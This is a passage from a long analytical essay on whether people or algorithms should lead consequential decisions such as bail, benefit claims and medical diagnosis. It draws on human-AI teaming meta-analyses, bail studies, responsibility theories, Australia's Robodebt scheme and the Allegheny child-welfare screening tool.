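In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations performed worse on average, across 370 effects, than the better of the person or the AI alone, but the results differed sharply depending on which of the two was better.

| Experiments | Combination against the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |
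| People alone were better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| Person and AI had separate sub-tasks (three experiments) | +0.22 |

*The last two gains could be due to chance.*

In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 90 per cent. The researchers used the same set-up for the fake hotel reviews discussed earlier, where people were much less accurate than the AI and the two together did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't tell a real review from a fake one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

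The split directly supports the second premise, because that premise covers only algorithms that are better than the people who may override them. But people with AI still outperformed people alone by 0.74 in the same experiments, so a hospital that is not allowed to automate has no reason to take the AI away from its doctors.

The studies in this analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all used systems older than today's language models. The loss for generative AI in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight with unusual results reduces it from 0.35 to 0.20. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the HIFA health forum, includes the abstract of a separate synthesis of 52 clinical studies. The synthesis found that AI can help clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI rarely do better than both clinicians alone and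 AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Gains were also larger when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first, which agrees with the trials of judging first described earlier.

The person's contribution can shrink quickly, as another experiment in the *Science* study shows. On five cases about patient management, the median score was 34 per cent for physicians with ordinary resources, 41 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 42 per cent for GPT-4 alone. An early version of o1 alone scored 89 per cent. If physicians had access to o1 but gave its advice as little weight as many radiologists give to AI advice, they would lose many more points than they could have lost with GPT-4.

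Two objections limit how far these results generalize. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten papers included feedback on whether people's answers were right.

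With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). When the AI also explained its answers, the gain with feedback was 0.30 and the loss without it was 0.31. Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the explained answers were correct. But no study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the gains could be zero. Feedback is also hard to provide where the argument matters most, because a claims examiner seldom learns whether a refusal was right.

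Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 per cent. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either, a result that one-way advice does not produce, so the second premise was false for this task. People also improved with a weak model that was right only 39 per cent of the time, and on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

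Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone. They did better on the questions it got right, mostly by deferring to it.

The conversation may have helped because people can check a step in a physics problem by working through it, whereas a judge has no such way to check whether a defendant will come back to court in March. The second premise is therefore most secure for one-way advice about future events, which is what most risk scores provide.

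### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail is the best-studied decision of this kind outside the laboratory. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may have a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, but judges often override these scores.

Comparing an algorithm's decisions with a judge's is difficult because courts learn only how released defendants behave. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned to court, so we can't tell which decision was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and the three main studies of bail each deal with it differently.

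Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City cases. Because some judges were more lenient than others while receiving similar defendants, the researchers could compare the algorithm with strict judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. The algorithm then chose the riskiest of these to jail, until as many people were jailed as under a strict judge. The defendants who remained free behaved better than those whom strict judges had released.

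In a wider simulation, they estimated that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people without more failures to appear. The simulation had to assume how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It also assumed that judges would follow every recommendation, which real judges do not.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who already had an algorithm's risk score for each defendant. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 per cent of defendants, they estimated how the 70 per cent with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. Because the rates matched, a judge's leniency did not affect the comparison, which tested only who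 was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Cases went to judges almost at random, so they could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from judges who had released more people with similar scores.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

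The two groups of judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

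This supports a narrower conclusion than that the algorithm should decide. A court that wanted the fewest failures could take the power to override away from most judges and leave it with those whose overrides had a good record. The court would need the results of about 100 overrides to distinguish a judge whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time, and it would have to estimate the results for people who stayed in jail.

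The third study seems to contradict the other two. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on a defendant's age and roughly eight facts from their criminal history. A judge chose between releasing a defendant on a promise to return and requiring a cash deposit, and saw the PSA's recommendation in a random subset of cases.

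Randomisation gets around the missing outcomes. Suppose that a judge sees the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and not in another 1,000, and releases 750 people without a deposit in each group. With the score, 100 of those released miss court and 650 return. Without it, 120 miss court and 630 return, so the score prevents 20 wrong releases. Nobody knows how many of the 250 people who had to pay in each group would have returned anyway. But because the cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would return. The judge released 20 more of them with the score, and so wrongly demanded money from about 20 fewer. In total, the score prevents about 40 errors.

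In the actual trial, showing the judge the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not measurably change the judge's error rate. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge did not see it and in 76 per cent when the judge did. The PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, and so would a large language model's.

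The explanation may be the PSA's threshold for recommending cash bail rather than how well it predicts. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. In the error rate, an unnecessary demand for cash counts the same as a wrong release, so demanding cash from someone with a 30 per cent risk of missing court is a mistake 70 per cent of the time. A strict rule will therefore make many errors even if it ranks defendants perfectly. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin trial shows that the court should not have let that recommendation decide its cases, but it does not show that the judge was better at predicting.

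Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation because of who will blame them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive recommendations. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, which fits the idea that judges fear less blame when a defendant reoffends if they followed a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who faced re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. To improve judges' overrides, courts may have to change the consequences judges face after a bad outcome as well as the information they have.

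### Is the prediction what the decision is for?

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. This makes the third premise true there, but few decisions have such a clear purpose.

Even there, missing outcomes can distort what an algorithm learns. Suppose that judges release young defendants only when their families come to court to support them. In the records, nearly all the young defendants who were released will have returned to court. An algorithm trained without data on family support will rate young defendants as low risk and recommend releasing all of them. At the claims agency, a model trained only on later checks of people who received benefit would make a similar mistake if examiners had already turned away the least credible claimants.

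Most decisions also serve several goals. The PSA produces separate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, into one recommendation. Whoever wrote that formula decided how many missed hearings are as bad as one assault, a question that data about defendants could not have settled.

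The scores do not measure the harm of jail either. Two defendants may both have a 60 per cent risk of misconduct, but if jailed, one would lose custody of a child and the other a weekend. By the threshold rule given at the start, a court may be right to release the first and jail the second.

A supporter can reply that the court should include children and jobs in the formula too. This works when people can list the relevant harms in advance and agree on their weights, and it lets everyone see the weights. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether their algorithm improved one goal at the expense of others. In their simulation, it could reduce failures to appear, violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. Judges' other goals are not a reason to keep judges in charge when following the prediction also serves those goals.

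The data often lack the outcome that matters, so developers predict a substitute, or proxy. Courts, for example, record arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that chose American patients for extra care. The software accurately predicted the cost of their treatment, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. An audit of its cost predictions would have missed this error. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

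The argument from accuracy is much stronger for adjusting insulin doses than for diagnosis in the emergency department, where naming the disease is only one part of deciding what to do. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Reaching the right dose is the purpose of adjusting it, and a blood test soon shows whether the AI has succeeded.

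### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for sometimes overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, even though the formula generally predicts cinema visits better than we do.

The example works because anyone can verify a broken leg, and its effect on an evening out is nearly certain and can be predicted without a theory of the professor's personality. The formula also leaves out broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data. If they were common, a statistician would add a variable for them, and no one would need to override the formula.

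The fact must also be strong enough evidence to outweigh the formula's prediction. A prediction of 90 per cent means odds of nine to one. A new fact brings those odds below even only if it is more than nine times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. Looking tired might be twice as common among those who stay at home, which would lower the probability only to 82 per cent. Someone who overrides the formula because the professor looks tired will usually be wrong, even though tiredness is evidence.

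As the software improves, fewer such overrides can be justified. Suppose that the claims agency's software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims. If examiners override 200 of its proposals, at most 50 of those overrides can be right. Their overrides can be right more often than wrong only if they make fewer than 100. In general, if the software's error rate is e, overrides can be right more than half the time only if examiners override less than 2e of its proposals.

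The limit is higher when one error is worse than the other. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, overturning proposed refusals is worthwhile as long as the examiner is right in more than a quarter of those cases. If 5 per cent of proposed refusals are wrong, examiners could justify overturning up to 20 per cent of them. The limit is also higher when the algorithm is poor. The Wisconsin judge departed from 24 per cent of the recommendations after seeing them, which could be sensible if more than 12 per cent were wrong. Forecasts of human behaviour are often that inaccurate.

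Examiners who stay under the limit on overrides still have to pick the right cases to override. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded from earlier research that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have done the same. They had private information about every defendant and treated too much of it as a reason to override the algorithm.

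It is therefore not enough to limit overrides to information the software never received, as suggested earlier for centaurs. The examiner should also be able to document the information, and it should be something that would change the result for almost any claimant. A stroke last week would qualify, but an impression that the claimant was exaggerating would not. If successful overrides keep relying on the same kind of information, the agency should add it to the software's inputs, and examiners should then no longer use it as a reason to override.

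## The argument from responsibility for keeping a person in charge

For grave decisions, defenders of human leadership reject the argument from accuracy's assumption that better outcomes matter more than having a person who can answer for them. When the state refuses a sick person an income, they say, someone must be able to explain the refusal, take the blame if it was careless and put it right. Nobody can fairly answer for a decision they neither understood nor controlled. Software can't answer for it either, because we can't blame or punish a program. So a person has to understand and control the decision, which in practice means leading it.

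The last step is the least secure, because people can control a system without leading every case it handles.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why learning machines weaken the link between control and responsibility. On the usual view, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is clear who is responsible, as it is with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

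A machine that keeps learning while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn there, and nobody in the building chose its behaviour. If nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, this leaves a responsibility gap.

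Having an expert check each result might close the responsibility gap. Matthias rejects this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without pathologists, because anyone who could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machine. That objection does not apply to a claims agency, which already has examiners and uses software to save their time. But a check saves time only if it is shorter than a full judgment, so the checker usually has less control than someone who judges the whole case.

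The gap is also narrower than Matthias suggests. Managers who know that their software gets 5 per cent of claims wrong can't predict which ones, but they can answer for accepting that rate. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help because they don't guarantee against errors, but we blame a driver for speeding even though he could not have known whom he would hit. The managers still can't tell a claimant why her claim was among the 50 in 1,000 that the software got wrong.

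Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to find new ways to assign responsibility for them. He did not conclude that people must lead every decision.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what kind of control would prevent such gaps. Their theory grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, but they intend it to apply more widely. They begin with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

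- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

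A system can give good results without tracking the right thing. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Claims software might likewise learn to approve people who had a charity's help with their forms, because they are usually entitled. It would usually be right, but it would reject an entitled claimant who filled in the form alone.

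Tracing fails when the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Developers may know that the software cannot read handwritten letters and assume that examiners will read them. An examiner may accept that she is responsible for the decision but believe that the software has read everything. If she then issues a refusal without seeing a consultant's handwritten note, no one both knew about the limitation and felt responsible for its effects.

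Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may lack the information or options to change anything important. But their conditions don't require a person in the loop in every case. The system can track the reasons of legislators or designers. A driverless car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules, not its owner's private reading of them. The person with the necessary understanding can be a manager.

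Their theory therefore favours human leadership mainly where nobody can list the relevant reasons in advance. If a claimant's ability to work depends on circumstances that no form covers, the software can't respond to them, and a person has to look at her case.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who is near a decision but does not control it may receive blame that belongs elsewhere. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

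Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

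In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and it rose so far that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

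Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but argues that people gave those mistakes too much weight compared with the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. She chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which in the 1980s gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. People blamed the manufacturer, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and partly because investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

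An approval rule can create a crumple zone in everyday work. In the earlier review example, 30 of the software's 50 wrong decisions went out with an examiner's signature. Whether the examiner deserves blame for one of them depends on whether a competent colleague with the same file, screen and ten minutes would have caught it. If tests with planted errors show that examiners catch only 40 per cent, missing one is the normal result of conditions the agency chose.

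Her signature still makes her easy to blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people often cannot do the checking that such policies require, and that the policies let agencies and software vendors escape accountability for harmful systems.

Blaming an examiner is fairer when she really leads, because she controls how she reaches her decision. But if an agency calls her the lead and still gives her ten minutes per claim, she takes the blame for decisions she has little control over, and her title makes this harder to see.

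### The claim to be heard

Having someone answerable for a decision matters mostly after it has gone wrong. A separate claim is that people are owed a judgment by someone who can hear their case, however the decision turns out.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) calls the underlying idea individual justice, meaning that we should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

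No predictive model can fully assess a person as an individual. A model gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result, based on what happened to earlier people who shared those features. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but a claimant who is one of four people with her age, diagnosis and work history still gets a result based on the other three. Binns argues that real individual assessment must be open to new kinds of information and reasoning, whereas a computer scientist's "decision problem" fixes the possible inputs beforehand. A person in the loop may provide this individual assessment by considering facts and mitigating circumstances that the algorithm leaves out.

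Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, applies a similar idea to criminal justice and concludes that more accurate or less biased predictions would not solve the problem. Sabera starts from negative retributivism, the view that the state may not punish people more than they deserve. A forecast based on what similar people have done can't make a defendant deserve a longer sentence, because it isn't something the defendant did. The argument doesn't apply directly to benefits, because refusing a claim is not a punishment.

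Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly in the *Fordham Law Review* that relying on quantifiable data can change the nature of the decision. At the claims agency, a count of medical appointments might replace the question "How does your pain affect your day?" They accept that people often review algorithms' output badly, so adding an examiner at the end would not necessarily bring back the original question.

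Human examiners also generalise. An examiner who thinks "people with this condition can usually manage a desk job" has put the claimant in a group, just as a model would. The claim to be heard is more convincing if it means that the decision-maker must be able to take in an unexpected fact and change the decision. A conversation allows that, but software that can interview people might too. Individual justice therefore supports a hearing more directly than it supports a human decision-maker.

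### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the main reasons for giving people a right to have a human make the state's decisions about them, and finds that none justifies it in general. Accuracy is not a general justification because machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that either could do. Human decisions don't always protect dignity either, since being ranked by a rushed official who may dislike the person can be more degrading than being ranked by an impersonal program. The hope of mercy is also a weak basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

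The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to look into it. Huq accepts that human review can help in such cases, but asks how a general right to it would affect the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives an example in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades. The grades are correct, but flawed human reviewers may raise some of them, which would add errors overall.

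The same can happen at the claims agency. Suppose the software refuses 300 claims, 15 of them wrongly. Ten of those 15 people appeal, and so do 90 of the people whose claims were correctly refused. If a panel corrects eight of the ten wrongful refusals but wrongly approves nine of the other 90 claims, the number of errors rises from 15 to 16. But if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the appeals prevent 24 units of harm and cause 9. If the agency counted only errors, it would abolish a useful appeal process.

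Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". This right would be enforceable in court and would also cover due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people who score 30 per cent turn out not to be entitled. Calibration alone is a weak standard. If 200 of 1,000 claimants are not entitled, software that gives every claimant a score of 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between any of them. A useful right would also have to cover how well the software separates claimants who are entitled from those who are not. Courts could enforce it only where someone finds out who was actually entitled, which at the claims agency again means checking a random sample.

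Huq and the defenders of human leadership disagree less than the two slogans suggest. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve a moral judgment, or where no measurable outcome captures what the decision is about. That leaves many grave decisions to people, though Huq thinks machines could decide welfare claims. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates Huq's proposal as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

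### Two wrongful refusals

Ruth and Daniel, two invented claimants, have the same back condition and are both entitled to benefit, but both are refused. Ruth's agency uses software that wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 entitled claimants, and she can appeal to a person who will hear her and can reverse the decision. Daniel's agency uses human examiners, who wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000. His examiner listened to him for 45 minutes and gave honest reasons for the refusal.

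Ruth can complain that nobody considered her circumstances before she lost her income. She has good days and bad days, and the form had no place to say so. The appeal resolves most of this complaint. If she wins, she has still spent months without money, though the agency can pay the arrears. If she loses, she has been refused, like Daniel, by a person who listened and made a mistake, but her risk of a wrongful refusal was less than half his to begin with.

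People affected by a decision are owed accuracy as well as a hearing. Daniel got a hearing, and he may have no complaint against the examiner, but he can complain that the agency exposed him to a much higher risk of a wrong decision than it needed to. He can't prove that the software would have paid him, but he doesn't have to, any more than a passenger has to wait for a crash before objecting to bad brakes.

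On these figures, Daniel has the stronger complaint if people in Ruth's position use their appeals. Suppose half of the 40 appeal and the panel corrects three quarters of those cases. That leaves 25 wrongful refusals, compared with 100 at Daniel's agency. His agency would still have about 63 if it offered the same appeal and people used it as often. But 20 of the 25 people still wrongly refused at Ruth's agency never had a hearing. Some of them may have been too ill or discouraged to ask for one, and those people have the strongest claim to be heard.

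The comparison also changes if the harm is irreversible. An agency can repay lost benefits, but a court can't give back a week in jail or the job a defendant lost because of it. When an appeal would come too late to undo the harm, the hearing has to happen before the decision takes effect.

A rule could partly answer both complaints by letting software award benefit but requiring an examiner to hear the claimant before any refusal. If the software proposed refusing 300 of 1,000 claims, the hearings would take 30 per cent of the time needed to hear everyone. The examiner would have to lead these hearings and have the power to reopen the question. If the examiner only signed the proposed refusals, Ruth would not get her hearing.

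### Answerable institutions and honest reasons

The claims agency could compensate people, publish its error rates and repair its software without assigning an examiner to each claim. Green would shift the focus of oversight to institutions, requiring agencies to justify their use of an algorithm and submit that justification to public review. Elish's cases also support focusing on institutions, since managers and regulators had more control over the conditions at Three Mile Island than the operators did. Compensation may require only an institution. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

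However, "the agency is responsible" can easily mean that no one is. One remedy, based on the tracing condition, is to name a manager who understands the software's limits, can suspend it and knows that she will have to answer for it. That would satisfy much of the argument from responsibility without requiring a person to lead the decision on each claim. But the manager still could not explain to Ruth why her claim was refused unless somebody had read Ruth's file.

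A second objection is that human explanations may be rationalisations. In the farming trial described earlier, analysts whose choices had followed a coin flip defended them with the AI agent's arguments. Huq doubts that human decisions are much more transparent than those of machines. Software even has an advantage, because an auditor can change one fact in a file, run the program again and see whether the result changes. The same test wouldn't work on an examiner who had met Daniel, because she would remember his walking stick.

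But a stated reason can be useful even if it was not the real one. If the examiner writes that Daniel can sit for six hours, his doctor can show that he cannot, and the refusal no longer has a basis. People can challenge reasons written by software in the same way. When a person writes the reason, she can also be blamed if she knew it was false.

### Do people find human-led decisions fairer?

In most of the recent experiments, people rate decisions by algorithms as less fair than human decisions. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Participants gave lower ratings of fairness, justice and trust when algorithms made decisions about staff and job applicants, and found the organisations less attractive to work for. The size of the effect depended on the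 type of interaction and on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

People's objections resemble the philosophers'. Participants in the studies in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) complained of arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The style of explanation affected their sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, which a real claimant who receives only one letter can't do.

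But ratings of fairness also depend on factors that have little to do with the quality of the decision. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people rated risk assessments as less fair when they came from an algorithm, even when accuracy and bias were equal. In an experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer found that the strongest single predictor of whether people thought an AI's decision was fair was whether it favoured them. If that holds for benefit claims, people whose claims are refused, whose views on the procedure matter most, will dislike almost any procedure.

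Participants in an online experiment preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, but they were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions and found them less fair. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports the experiment, by the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition.

Putting a person in the procedure seems to make decisions look fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants saw the algorithm as less fair than the human, and the human reviewer at least narrowed the gap. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*,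 Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the decision-maker's profile also affected perceived fairness, by changing how able and honest people thought the decision-maker was.

These results support telling people that a competent human has the final say. An agency can tell them this as easily under an approval rule as under human-as-lead, because a claimant who receives a signed letter can't see whether the examiner spent 45 minutes or ten seconds on her case.

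## The argument from unforeseen errors and lost skill

Another argument for keeping people in charge is that they can catch errors the software's builders did not foresee. Algorithms sometimes make such errors, and because the same software handles every case, it repeats them across all of them. People who know the cases first-hand can notice the problem and stop it, but they lose that skill if they stop practising. On this view, an organisation should have people lead decisions even when the software is usually more accurate, because a few extra errors in ordinary years are better than a disaster.

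### One mistake, many cases

Suppose the claims agency's examiners get 5 per cent of claims wrong, independently of one another. In a year with 1,000 claims, they would make about 50 errors, almost always between 36 and 64. Now suppose that software has a 5 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. It would also average 50 errors a year in the long run, but they would all come in about one year in 20. An appeals panel that can handle 50 wrong decisions a year could not handle 1,000 at once.

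Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how far a single mistake can spread. It used simple automation, not machine learning, to divide an income figure evenly over time and compare the result with what people had reported.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the figures employers gave the tax office, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more precise pay figures. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

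Robodebt removed most of this checking. Recipients got a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for wages from five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would not call. If recipients did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

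By law, however, benefit depended on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Imagine a student who earned $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights without claiming benefit, then earned nothing for 16 fortnights while on benefit. Her $13,000 for the year averages $500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 16 fortnights. She receives a demand for $3,200, plus a 10 per cent penalty, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

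In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. Of everyone the online system had dealt with by late January 2017, 76 per cent (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that in this phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

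The government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. After several class actions, the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

Robodebt is strong evidence that automated mistakes spread, but a poor example of an unforeseen mistake, because lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

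People can also repeat a mistake. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". But in 2015 the department had run a manual version of the scheme, in which staff used the same tax data to claim a debt if nobody replied. Officers who follow a bad rule produce the same bad debts, though more slowly. The old system protected people because it required officers to find out when the person had actually earned the money.

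A repeated mistake is also easier to undo. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it and cancel them all. If hundreds of officers had each misjudged files in their own way, nobody could have listed the affected debts.

Many people noticed the fault early. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and members of the appeals tribunal had set some debts aside because averages could not prove what anyone had earned. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging income for everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, after two court cases and advice from the government's Solicitor-General. The tribunal members had their own information and good judgment, but they could decide only the cases in front of them.

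### The Allegheny hotline

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence that staff can resist a fault in software. Call workers there hear reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each one, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

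*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the score affects the decision. Two models use county records to estimate each child's chance of being removed from home and chance of being reported to the hotline again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

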